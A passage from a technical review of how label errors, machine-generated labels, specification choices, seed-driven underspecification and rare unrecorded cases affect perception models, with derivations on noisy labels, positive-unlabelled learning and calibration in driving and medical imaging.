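Smaller projects report similar savings:

- Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues (2026), in *MotionSync*, a study from Qualcomm, trained a detector on 25% of the human labels plus machine labels and reached 96.9% of the mAP that it achieved with all the human labels.
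- *UniLiPs* (2026) reports that on highway data, a detector trained on 20% human and 80% machine labels came close to one trained on human labels alone.
- *MonoSOWA* (2025) describes a detector that trained on machine labels first and then on 25% of the human ones. It outperformed a detector trained from scratch on all of them.
- *Drones as Annotators* (2026) combined drone images with lidar to produce labels that were competitive with manual ones, but only at moderate IoU thresholds.

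All of these except the drone project used some human labels, so the evidence is stronger for reducing human annotation than for eliminating it.

### How much quality can quantity replace?

If errors are random, theory gives an approximate exchange rate. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, treat a noisy label as a fraction λ of an expert one. For two equally common classes and a share η of wrong labels,

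λ = 1 − H(η), where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

H(η) measures the uncertainty about the true class that remains once the noisy label is known. λ is about 0.53 at an error rate of 10% and about 0.28 at 20%. By this estimate, 10,000 labels with 20% random errors are worth about 2,800 perfect ones. The noisy labels are better value if each costs less than 28% of the price of an expert label, and machine labels cost far less than that.

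In *Good Enough?*, Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of realistic label errors in medical imaging. They used four collections of abdominal CT scans, each with between 100 and 5,200 cases, in which the reference labels outline organs. They replaced these labels with the outputs of seven segmentation models and trained the same network on each version. The replacement labels' average overlap with the originals ranged from 39 to 95, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

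Better labels generally produced better networks, but with diminishing returns. In the collections of 100 and 200 cases, improving labels that were already good still improved performance considerably. With 5,200 cases, performance levelled off early, which Jaus and colleagues take as a sign that volume compensates for imperfect labels. The collections also differ in which organs they cover, so size may not be the whole reason. Comparing subsets of different sizes from a single collection would be a cleaner test.

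They also tried using the machine-labelled scans only for pre-training, then training the network further on a small clean dataset. In this case they found no evidence that the quality of the machine labels mattered, and even the worst labels gave a significant improvement over no pre-training. They suggest that the network learns general structure from pre-training and precise detail from the clean data. High-quality labels remained essential for a network used without further training.

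Adding training data also has diminishing returns. In the Waymo study, more examples always reduced the loss, but by less and less. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the repetitiveness of driving data and partly to the quality of the machine labels, though they did not separate the two effects.

### Where the tolerance runs out

The original argument is weaker for machine labels because their errors have a common source. Different annotators make different mistakes, but a single labelling model makes the same mistake on every similar image, so averaging over more images reproduces the mistake more closely instead of cancelling it out.

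Xu and colleagues build this into their theory. If a network trains on g expert labels alone, its avoidable error shrinks roughly as α/g^β, where α and β depend on the task. If machine labels dominate the training set, the error cannot fall below a floor δ, the systematic error of the labelling model. Machine labels therefore stop helping once the expert labels alone would do as well, at

g* = (α/δ)^(1/β)

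For example, the crossover comes at 100 expert labels when α = 1, β = ½ and δ = 0.1. Halving δ, the labelling model's systematic error, raises the crossover to 400.

The prediction was tested on three medical benchmarks, using labels produced by BiomedCLIP, a biomedical foundation model. The metric was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

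| Benchmark | Expert labels at the crossover | Largest loss of AUC beyond it | Machine errors compared with random errors at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (tissue slides) | about 100 | 0.10 | worse by 0.09–0.11 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 20–50 | 0.14 | worse by 0.08–0.20 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | 250–500 | 0.08 | better by 0.03–0.04 |

The chest X-rays are an exception because the foundation model could roughly tell normal from abnormal images, which helped with many separate diagnoses. A larger classifier did not overcome the limit. On the tissue slides, six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters all levelled off at an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865.

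These crossovers are far below the 600,000 human-annotated segments at Waymo, where machine labels still helped, probably for two reasons. Waymo trained its labelling model on its own human annotations and gave it future frames, which should make δ small. Waymo also used the human labels last, whereas Xu and colleagues mixed both kinds together. Jaus and colleagues found that later training on clean data makes up for poor early labels, so the order may matter as much as the proportions. The Qualcomm study also indicates that machine labels have to add information the model does not already contain. Retraining its object tracker on the tracker's own raw output made it worse, but retraining on output refined with the whole recording gave 73% of the benefit of human labels.

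Tests with random errors also understate the harm that real errors do. Saif and colleagues compared four kinds of error in satellite-image labels, each adjusted to lower measured label quality by the same amount. Random offsets did the least damage on all nine datasets. They left out random flips of single pixels because earlier work had shown that networks tolerate these better than structured errors. For five datasets they also had real imperfect labels, such as those from older land-cover maps. On four of the five, the real errors did more damage than the simulated errors chosen to match them.

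The argument is even weaker for detection than for classification, because missing annotations do not cancel out even when they are random. In the earlier calculation, if annotators had missed 60% of the pedestrians at random instead of 5%, p would settle at 0.4, and a vehicle that ignores detections below 0.5 would ignore every pedestrian. Average precision might hardly change, since a pedestrian scored at 0.4 still ranks above a lamp post at 0.01. This may partly explain why a BDD detector in the study by Griffin and colleagues kept 62% of its score although its training labels covered only a quarter of the objects that people had marked.

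Averages over classes can also hide much larger losses in some classes. For cars in BDD, detectors trained on human labels had an average precision of 0.739, and the best result with machine labels was 0.607. For the class "rider", detectors trained on human labels reached 0.313, and none of the nine machine-labelled versions with published class scores exceeded 0.044. For motorcycles the figures were 0.320 and 0.044. Some of the foundation models had not labelled a single rider in 70,000 training images, apparently because the word "rider" was too ambiguous as a prompt. Labelling more images with the same prompt would only add more unlabelled riders, but Griffin and colleagues think a more descriptive class name could fix the problem.

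## The case that specification and system design matter more than data

The missing riders in the BDD comparison could be as much the fault of whoever chose the ambiguous prompt as of the data. People who hold the third position on data defects usually look for causes of this kind. They accept that wrong labels exist and can do harm, but they object to treating the dataset as the origin of a failure that the instructions, the training procedure, the sensors or the decision about where the vehicle may drive could have prevented.

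### Seven influences on perception

Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, give a useful map of these alternatives. They treat perception as a form of measurement. An engineer who measures a length never knows the true value, so good practice is to list everything that could throw the reading off and estimate the combined effect. "Perceptual uncertainty" is their name for the doubt that remains about the true state of a scene after the system has interpreted it, and they list seven factors that influence it:

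| Factor | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | What counts as an instance | Whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian |
| Development coverage | Whether the training and test scenes cover the concept and the operational design domain | Too few wheelchair users |
| Scene | Whether the scene allows more than one interpretation | A person half hidden by a parked van |
| Sensors | Whether range, resolution, noise and placement suffice | A distant person who fills only a few pixels |
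| Labelling | Whether annotators agree and avoid slips | A box of the wrong size |
| Model | What the model learned, given its type, capacity, data and training procedure | A detector that relies on the background |
| Operation | Whether real use resembles development | A camera out of alignment |

Coverage and labelling are properties of the dataset that affect what the model learns. A vaguely defined concept makes both worse, because developers do not know which scenes to collect and annotators interpret the same scene differently. Other factors are largely independent of the dataset. For example, if a van hides most of a child, perfect labels do not make the child more visible.

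Czarnecki and Salay's position paper contains no measurements and does not weight the seven factors it lists. Two of the seven concern the dataset, but this does not mean that data cause two-sevenths of failures.

### A label is right only relative to a specification

Czarnecki and Salay, for example, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian under this definition. Someone standing on a scooter probably is not, and a child about to run off the pavement counts only if "road" includes the pavement.

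Suppose a car hits a man on a scooter, and investigators find that the training data has no bounding boxes around people on scooters. If the labeling guidelines required those boxes, the annotators made mistakes. If the guidelines asked only for pedestrians and classed people on scooters as riders, the labels were correct, and the mistake was ordering a dataset without riders for a car that must avoid them. If the guidelines didn't mention scooters, the labels were neither right nor wrong. The images, labels and trained model are identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart by inspecting the dataset.

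Correct labels can also become wrong when the requirements change. A perception expert told Saeeda and colleagues about having to add a new property to the requirements and send finished batches back for correction, even though they had been right when the annotators delivered them.

Some failures would occur even with perfect annotation. Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, studied a system that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans in two steps. A detector draws a box, and a general-purpose model then outlines the object inside it. The "enhancing" part of a tumour often forms a rim around a centre of dead tissue, in which case the tightest box around the rim also fits the whole tumour core. In three groups of patients, the two regions had identical boxes on 48%, 85% and 99% of the image slices that contained both. Even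 with a perfect box, the outlining model tended to return the whole core, overestimating the enhancing tissue by a median of 41% to 50%. A better detector would not help, because the error comes from the decision to describe the target with a box, which cannot distinguish the two regions.

A specification also has to define which errors matter most. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the usual classification loss does not account for the difference. Engineers can give dangerous errors more weight in the loss without changing the labels.

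The specification argument is weaker for obvious objects. In the driving data that Kang and colleagues examined, a vendor and an auditor both missed a motorcycle that any sensible definition would have included. There is also a limit to how much specifications can be improved. One quality expert told Saeeda and colleagues that unambiguous annotation requirements are impossible because images are inherently ambiguous, and a data scientist said that guidelines cannot be both concise and complete. Abrecht and colleagues see it as a strength of neural networks that they work on problems nobody can specify in detail. For such problems, the training examples serve as part of the specification, so improving the data is one way to improve the specification. A thousand consistent boxes around people on scooters, for example, may convey the requirement better than another page of guidelines.

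### Identical data, different models

Even with a complete specification and labels that match it, the training data may not determine how the model behaves in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Other researchers study the same situation through the "Rashomon set", which *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) defines as all models f whose loss L is within a small margin ε of the loss of the best model f*:

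L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

If the models all have about the same test score, an arbitrary factor such as the random starting weights determines which one a team gets.

A toy model shows how this happens. Let a detector compute its pedestrian score as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if there is a human outline and x₂ is 1 if there are crossing stripes underfoot. In the training images, every pedestrian is on a crossing and every crossing has a pedestrian, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays as it was at the start. If the starting weights are a and b, training ends at

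w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2

The detector ends with w₁ = 0.9 when its weights start at 0.4 and −0.4, and with w₁ = 0.3 when they start at −0.2 and 0.2. Both versions give a score of 1 for every pedestrian on a crossing, but for a person who crosses elsewhere, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.3.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for this effect by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

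The seed can also affect confidence. The same researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The calibration of two copies was nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for a fifth.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, later clarified what the seed changes. He trained 1,000 smaller classifiers and subtracted the variation caused by using a limited number of test images. The remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same kinds of object. Nearly all runs are therefore equally good on familiar data, and choosing the one with the best test score gains almost nothing. The runs show real differences on unfamiliar data, although Jordan does not know why.

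Tests on perception models show a similar pattern. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (2026), Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues trained an eye disease grading model four times and tested it on images from another collection. *Rethinking Cross-Sensor Domain Adaptation for Bridge Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports three runs of a model that labels points in 3D scans of bridges, tested on scans from the original sensor and a different one.

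| Model | Runs | Score on familiar data | Score on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (accuracy, %) | 50 | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 19.7 ± 2.4 |
| Eye-disease grader (agreement with experts, 1 is perfect) | 4 | 0.882 ± 0.009 | 0.410 ± 0.057 |
| Bridge scans (mean IoU, %) | 3 | 62.6 ± 0.39 | 52.2 ± 1.88 |

The four eye-disease graders found between 16% and 35% of the patients in the new collection who needed a referral. The effect is not always so large. Kaşkaya and Şen trained three tumour-core detectors that differed only in their seed and had almost the same detection score. On patients from Nigeria, the overlap between the system's final outlines and the reference outlines varied by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. For whole tumours, which are easier to box, a second seed changed the detector's contribution to the error by at most 0.016.

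*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested a model that controls a car directly from camera images and found that its success rate in dense traffic could vary by up to 42% across 12 runs. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet reduced this variation only to 38% in dense traffic, but from 23% to 4% on empty roads.

These experiments show that the dataset alone does not determine a model's behaviour, but they do not show that the seed matters more than the data. In every row of the table, the average drop on unfamiliar data is at least five times the standard deviation between runs. All 50 classifiers did badly on pixelated images, and D'Amour and colleagues say that a mismatch between training and use should produce the same defects in identically trained models. Some of the shared drop could also come from the architecture, which was the same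 for all 50.

More varied data can also reduce underspecification. In the toy model, a few images of people away from crossings would force w₁ to 1. In practice, it is hard to know which images to add, because the ordinary test score does not show that anything is missing. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour the application requires.

### Cases that no dataset contains

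More data helps only with cases that someone manages to record. Abrecht and colleagues argue that the variety of real traffic is practically infinite and that some rare events matter as much for safety as common ones because they are so severe. Traffic also changes as fashions and vehicles change, and sensors age.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, and each occurs at random once per 10 million kilometres. A team that records 1 million kilometres has a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, chance of recording any given kind, so it will miss about 900 of them. If it records ten times as much, it will still miss about 370. A fleet that then drives 100 million kilometres will encounter each of those 370 kinds about ten times, which makes about 3,700 encounters with situations absent from the data. If the team recorded 100 million kilometres, it would capture almost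 all of the 1,000 kinds, but probably not situations that are a hundred times rarer.

If no dataset can be complete, the system has to remain safe when the model meets something unfamiliar. A second type of sensor can help, because radar may detect a man in a carnival costume as a solid object even when the camera model does not recognise him. Developers can restrict the operational design domain to conditions they have tested. They can also add a monitor that warns of unfamiliar input. Czarnecki and Salay describe one that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the vehicle can slow down or hand over control. Some accident investigators have faulted system design choices rather than the training data.

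Kaşkaya and Şen provide some evidence that monitoring works. Their two-step system failed badly on 9 of the 95 patients from Nigeria, mainly because the detector drew no box on slices that contained a tumour. A simple check on the detector's output caught eight of the nine failures, with nine false alarms among the other 86 patients. But they designed the check after seeing the failures, so it still needs to be tested on new patients. A second model, which finds tumours without boxes, failed on only two of the nine. But it was trained on different data, which may have included some of these patients, so its design may not fully explain the better result.

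Safeguards also depend on data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 versions of a classifier, each trained differently. Many of the methods that ranked best overall were mediocre on some versions, and developers typically validate such methods on only one version. A monitor that learns what is normal from a defective dataset may also treat the defect as normal. The open-world argument shows convincingly that better data alone cannot ensure safety, but it does not establish how many failures come from cases that a better dataset could have included. Estimating that requires tests of coverage.

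### Can the claim about data be tested?

The open-world argument also raises a problem of definition. If every unrepresented condition within the operational design domain is a data defect, then every model failure on an unfamiliar case reveals one. The common definition of data quality as "fitness for purpose" is broader still, because any model failure then means that the data did not fit the purpose. This makes the claim that poor data quality causes failures true by definition, so no failure could count against it, and it cannot help anyone decide whether to spend money on labels, sensors or brakes.

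People who think data matters more can reply by naming a particular defect and how often it occurs. For example, they might predict that removing the bounding boxes of a random 20% of pedestrians in nighttime training images will raise a detector's miss rate at night by at least five percentage points. Anyone can run this experiment, and the result may show that the prediction is wrong.

Boumeshed and colleagues tested several causes in this way. They found copies of training or validation images in the test set, which can inflate a score, but removing them changed the agreement with experts only from 0.873 to 0.866. Agreement fell from 0.455 to 0.326 when the new images did not receive a contrast adjustment that the training images had received. That loss came from an error in the processing software, with no change to the training data. They also found 52 pairs of duplicate training images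 with conflicting grades but did not retrain the model without them, so the effect of that label defect is unknown.

Underspecification makes such experiments more expensive. If separate training runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of two groups of n runs has a standard error of

σ√(2/n)

For the eye-disease grader on new images, σ is 0.057. Comparing one model trained on clean data with one trained on defective data would give a standard error of 0.08, large enough to hide a substantial effect. Researchers would need about 11 runs in each group for an effect of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. The contrast experiment avoided this problem because it used the same trained model both times.

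Controlled experiments can support specific claims about data defects, because a team can fix the specification, the architecture and the test, vary one defect and measure the change. They give weaker support to the general claim that data are the "root cause" of perception failures. Measuring the effect of a defect at a rate of 20% does not show how often real datasets have that rate. Also, more than one remedy may be enough to prevent the same failure. Kaşkaya and Şen's system handled nine tumours badly. Four of these were low in the brain and near the midline, a location that the researchers found in none of the detector's 258 training patients. More scans of such tumours might have prevented those four failures, and a check on the output could have sent most of the nine patients to a doctor for review. An experiment can measure the benefits and drawbacks of each remedy, but it cannot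 determine whether the missing scans or the missing check was the root cause.

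## What label errors do to a model's decisions and confidence

A short derivation shows which kinds of label error average out and which do not, so it can settle part of the disagreement about data defects without an experiment. It also shows that a model can keep making the right decisions while its confidence is wrong.

### From wrong labels to wrong scores

Let g be the share of regions that really contain a pedestrian among a large number of image regions that look alike to the detector. With perfect labels, the detector should learn to give each of these regions a score of g. As in the earlier calculation with 1,000 pedestrians, the score settles at the share of regions that carry the label, so with faulty labels the detector learns a score other than g.

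Suppose annotators miss a real pedestrian with probability m and mark a pedestrian where there is none with probability s. The labelled regions then consist of (1 − m)g real pedestrians and s(1 − g) spurious ones, so

learned score = (1 − m)g + s(1 − g)

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives this formula in a few lines, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same relation for a family of other training objectives. Three special cases cover most of the argument about averaging:

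| Kind of error | Learned score | Example | Effect if the detector reports scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips (m = s = w) | (1 − 2w)g + w | w = 0.2 turns 0.95 into 0.77 | None, as long as w is below 0.5 |
| Missing annotations only (s = 0) | (1 − m)g | m = 0.25 turns 0.6 into 0.45 | Detection needs g above 0.5/(1 − m), here 0.67 |
| Spurious labels only (m = 0) | g + s(1 − g) | s = 0.5 turns 0.1 into 0.55 | Regions that probably hold no pedestrian count as detections |

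Symmetric flips pull every score towards 0.5 but never across it. They are the two-class version of the random labels that Rolnick and colleagues added to their training sets. Decisions made at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but decisions made at other thresholds can change. With w = 0.2, all scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so a vehicle designed to react to anything with a 10% chance of being a person would react to empty road.

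Missing annotations only lower the score. At a missing rate of m = 0.25, the detector misses every region whose true probability of containing a pedestrian is below two thirds. At m = 0.5 and above, it detects no pedestrians at all, as in the earlier example where 60% of them were unlabelled. Adding more data with the same missing rate does not help.

The harm from spurious labels depends on where they fall. A hundred stray boxes spread over a million similar patches of road give s = 0.0001, which is too small to matter. This may partly explain why extra boxes did less harm than missing ones in the machine-labelled datasets described earlier. But suppose nine out of ten human shapes at bus stops are figures on posters, so that g is 0.1, and annotators box half of the posters as people. The learned score is then 0.55, and the detector reports a pedestrian at every one of these posters.

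With more than two classes, label errors can change a model's decision even when most labels are right. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the best decisions stay the same if and only if the most probable class is still the most common label. Say a blurred figure is a pedestrian with probability 0.5, a cyclist with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.2. If annotators label 30% of pedestrians as cyclists, the label shares become 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 for "cyclist", and the decision changes to "cyclist". The decision would stay the same if they spread these errors evenly over ten other classes.

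### When a lower threshold is enough

The effect of missing annotations can be corrected if every pedestrian has the same probability m of being left unannotated. The missing annotations then multiply every score by 1 − m, which leaves the ranking of regions and the average precision unchanged. With m = 0.25, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.375 restores exactly the decisions that a detector with perfect labels would make. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the idea to signals from gamma-ray telescopes, notes that the only difficulty is then finding the threshold.

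A team can estimate the right threshold without knowing which labels are missing. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, considered a training set in which every label is correct but only some of the positive examples have one. The other examples are a mixture of positives and negatives. This setting is now called positive-unlabelled learning. They proved that if the labelled examples are a random selection of the positives, then

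learned score = c × true probability

where c is the chance that a positive example has a label, or 1 − m in the notation above. They estimated c by averaging the learned score over labelled examples held back from training. In a synthetic test, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2.

The estimate treats a labelled example's score as c × 1 because the example is certainly positive. This assumes that positives are also unmistakable from their appearance. Suppose c is 0.75 and the labelled pedestrians include many blurred figures, so that the average g across all the labelled pedestrians is 0.8. Their average score is then 0.6. A team that takes 0.6 as c would set its threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.375 and raise more false alarms than it intended.

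The bigger problem is that m is seldom constant. Consider two regions, with invented rates:

| Region | True probability g | Missing rate m | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant person, clearly visible to the sensors | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Nearby shape, perhaps a person | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The scores are now in the wrong order. To report distant people whose g is above 0.5, the team would have to lower the threshold to 0.2, but the detector would then also report nearby shapes with a g of only 0.22, so no single threshold suits both distances. In the extreme case from the first section, where annotators overlooked every pedestrian at night, m is 1 and the score is 0 at any g, so changing the threshold cannot help.

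Not every variation in m does this damage. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a case in which positives go unlabelled more often the more they resemble negatives. If a positive's chance of being labelled equals g, for instance, a region with a g of 0.9 gets a score of 0.81 and one with a g of 0.5 gets 0.25. Both scores are too low, but they stay in the correct order. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad range of uneven errors preserves the order.

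Whether missing labels on distant people are harmless in this sense depends on why annotators missed them. If the figures were too blurred for anyone to recognise, the detector probably has low confidence in them too, and the ranking may hold. But an annotator who looks only at the camera image may miss a person in the dark who is clearly visible in the lidar data. The missing label then trains a detector that uses both sensors not to detect a person it could have recognised.

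Teams can check whether their labels are missing at a constant rate. According to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), a constant rate is unlikely in many situations, and it holds exactly when the labelled positives have the same distribution of features as all positives. For example, if careful re-labelling of a sample shows that 30% of pedestrians are under 50 pixels tall, but only 15% of those in the original labels are, the annotators missed small pedestrians more often.

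A team that knows how the labelling rate varies with distance can correct for it by setting a separate threshold for each distance, or by reweighting the training data as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) proposes. With reweighting, a labelled example that had a 40% chance of being labelled counts as 2.5 positives, 1.5 of which are hidden among the unlabelled data. This corrects the total number of positives, but it relies on a few labelled distant people to represent all the others, and it fails if the annotators labelled none.

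### Training detectors on incomplete labels

Yang and colleagues built a detector on their point that the absence of a box is weak evidence. To see what happens to unlabelled objects during training, they first hid a random 10% of the boxes in PASCAL VOC and tested a detector on each image just before and just after it trained on that image. The detector kept finding hidden objects because it had learned from labelled objects of the same class in other images, but it found fewer of them immediately after training on the image itself. Over the first five passes through the data, it found more of the hidden objects overall, though always a smaller share of them than of the labelled ones. This fits the formula, which predicts that a missing rate of 10% lowers scores only slightly.

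Their positive-unlabelled loss subtracts an estimate of what the hidden objects add to the "background" penalty:

L = πP₊ + max(0, U₋ − πP₋)

Here π is the share of regions that contain an object, P₊ is the average penalty on labelled objects, U₋ is the average penalty for treating unlabelled regions as background, and P₋ is the average penalty for treating labelled objects as background. For example, suppose that 10% of the regions contain unlabelled pedestrians and that the detector gives all pedestrians, labelled or not, a score of 0.9. Each unlabelled pedestrian incurs a penalty of −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3, which adds 0.23 to U₋. πP₋ is also 0.23, so subtracting it cancels the addition. The max prevents a flexible network from lowering its loss by making the bracket negative.

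The method improved results on datasets whose original labels are incomplete. On part of OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, mAP rose from 33.6 to 36.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and from 20.7 to 25.7 at 0.75. Detection of lesions in the DeepLesion CT scans also improved. On PASCAL VOC and COCO with their full labels, the gain was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

The correction has three limits. It uses labelled objects to represent unlabelled ones, so it relies on the assumption that the two look alike. It estimates π as the share of regions that the detector itself scores at 0.5 or higher, so it misses people whom the detector already scores lower. Yang and colleagues also changed only the first stage of Faster R-CNN, although the soft-sampling paper attributes most of the damage to the second stage.

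More recent methods try to find the unlabelled objects instead of correcting for their number. *MonoSAOD* (2026) describes a shift from reducing the penalty on unlabelled regions to filling them with pseudo-labels, which are boxes that the model predicts during training. Both approaches are still in use. *SPWOOD* (2026), for instance, reduces the penalty whenever the detector is confident about an object in an unlabelled region. As a result, the detector presumably also learns less from its confident errors, such as mistaking a figure on a poster for a person.

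Pseudo-labels can only recover missing labels for objects the model already partly recognises. *S²Teacher* (2025) gives examples from detectors trained on aerial images with only 10% of the annotations. At a missing rate of 90%, the formula allows a score of at most 0.1, and the detector without pseudo-labels did miss the object shown. One pseudo-label method found the aeroplanes but gave them a confidence of only about 0.3. *MonoSAOD* warns that most such methods select pseudo-labels by confidence, which is unreliable when the model must also estimate an object's position in 3D. If annotators missed distant people most often, distant people also get the lowest scores, so a confidence cut-off will tend to exclude them again. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) adds that these methods still treat every object outside the list of classes as background.

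### What the formulas leave out

The formulas apply to a detector that has unlimited training data and is flexible enough to fit the label distribution exactly. Real detectors differ from this one in several ways, not all of which worsen the effects of label errors.

A detector that cannot tell two groups apart gives both the same score, somewhere between the scores that the formula predicts for each. For example, a detector that could not use size or distance would score near and distant people the same. A network that trains for too long on limited data memorises individual labels. Its score for a mislabelled pedestrian then drifts towards 0 instead of settling at 1 − m, and its errors on new images become harder to predict.

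Designers also weight the loss, which changes the scores directly. The transformer-based detector of Carion and colleagues gives leftover predictions a tenth of the usual weight. In a simplified version of that loss, a region labelled "pedestrian" with frequency q gets a score of

q/(q + 0.1(1 − q))

An unmistakable pedestrian with a missing rate m of 60% has q = 0.4, and weighting would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.87. But weighting would also raise the score of a region where only one label in twenty is "pedestrian" from 0.05 to 0.34. Because weighting raises all scores without changing their order, it acts like a lower threshold and has the same weakness when m varies.

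The derivation therefore predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size, which researchers have to measure by deleting and adding boxes in real training sets.

### Right decisions, wrong confidence

Most research on label errors measures accuracy. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, asked what the same errors do to confidence. They considered K classes and labels that are wrong with probability w, where every wrong class is equally likely. The rate w may differ from one input to the next but must stay below (K − 1)/K, which keeps the right label more common than any other. If the true probability of a class is g, a network trained with the usual loss approaches

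(1 − wK/(K − 1))g + w/(K − 1)

For two classes this is the symmetric formula from before. They drew four conclusions from it.

For any given image, the formula applies the same increasing linear function to every class's probability, so the most probable class stays the most probable. The network therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels, even if annotators err more on some images than on others. Olmin and Lindsten think this explains why networks often seem robust to label errors when training stops early enough. However, the ranking across images can change. A region with g = 0.95 and w = 0.4 gets a probability of 0.59, while one with g = 0.7 and w = 0.05 gets 0.68.

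Second, the network becomes less certain on average. Entropy, the H in the earlier exchange rate between noisy and expert labels, measures this uncertainty. It is 0.29 bits for a true probability of 0.95 and 0.78 bits for the learned probability of 0.77.

The third conclusion is that the network is no longer calibrated, because it is right more often than its confidence implies. Lower confidence alone would not make it miscalibrated if its accuracy were equally low. The label errors pull the top class's probability towards 1/K, which it can never start below, so the network's confidence is always at or below the true probability. For example, 95% of the regions that the detector scores at 0.77 contain a pedestrian.

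In one experiment, a small network had to separate two rings of points. Trained on 5,000 points with 20% of the labels flipped, it classified 98.4% of 1,000 clean test points correctly, compared with 99.2% for the same network trained on clean labels. A map of its predicted probabilities showed visibly higher uncertainty across the whole plane. Reporting only accuracy would miss this effect and make the flipped labels seem nearly harmless.

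Fourth, loss functions designed to resist label errors do not solve the problem. Such a loss has the same best solution with or without the errors. An example is mean absolute error, which for two classes has an expected value of

2g(1 − f) + 2(1 − g)f

where f is the network's score. This is a straight line in f, so its lowest point is always at one end: f = 1 if g is above 0.5 and f = 0 if it is below. A figure with a 70% chance of being a pedestrian gets a confidence of 100%. The usual loss makes the network too cautious when labels are noisy, while this one makes it too sure of itself even when they are clean.

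These losses may not prevent memorisation either. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks on handwritten digits with up to half of the labels changed. With mean absolute error as the loss and random starting weights, accuracy on clean test images stayed high. When they started from the weights of a network that had already memorised the wrong labels, the network still fitted those labels and reached a lower training loss than it had from random weights. The apparent robustness arose because training from random weights got stuck before reaching this better fit to the training labels.

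### Under-confident about people, over-confident about posters

Olmin and Lindsten's results concern errors that spread evenly over the wrong classes, but errors in detection data are usually skewed toward one class. The three formulas show that missing annotations make a detector under-confident about real pedestrians, while spurious labels on lookalikes such as posters make it over-confident that they are pedestrians. The same detector can have both problems, and an average over all its detections could hide them.

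Modern networks tend to be over-confident even without label errors, so adding errors can at first appear to improve calibration. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) injected errors into the labels of a text model and recorded its expected calibration error (ECE). ECE groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so it does not distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence.

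| Errors added to the labels | Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, symmetric | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, symmetric | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, symmetric | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20%, between easily confused options | −7.2 | 8.9 |

With 10% label errors, the expected calibration error (ECE) is slightly better than with clean labels, although the model has gone from over-confident to under-confident. The trend agrees with the theory, but there was only one training run for each kind of error. The labels used to adjust the model's confidence afterwards also contained the same errors, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of errors in training from the effect of errors in the adjustment.

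Calibration is harder to measure for detectors than for classifiers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that researchers usually replace accuracy with precision. A pedestrian that the detector misses has no confidence score and is left out of the calculation. A detector could therefore miss half of all pedestrians and still be perfectly calibrated by this measure. The many detections with scores near zero can also dominate the average.

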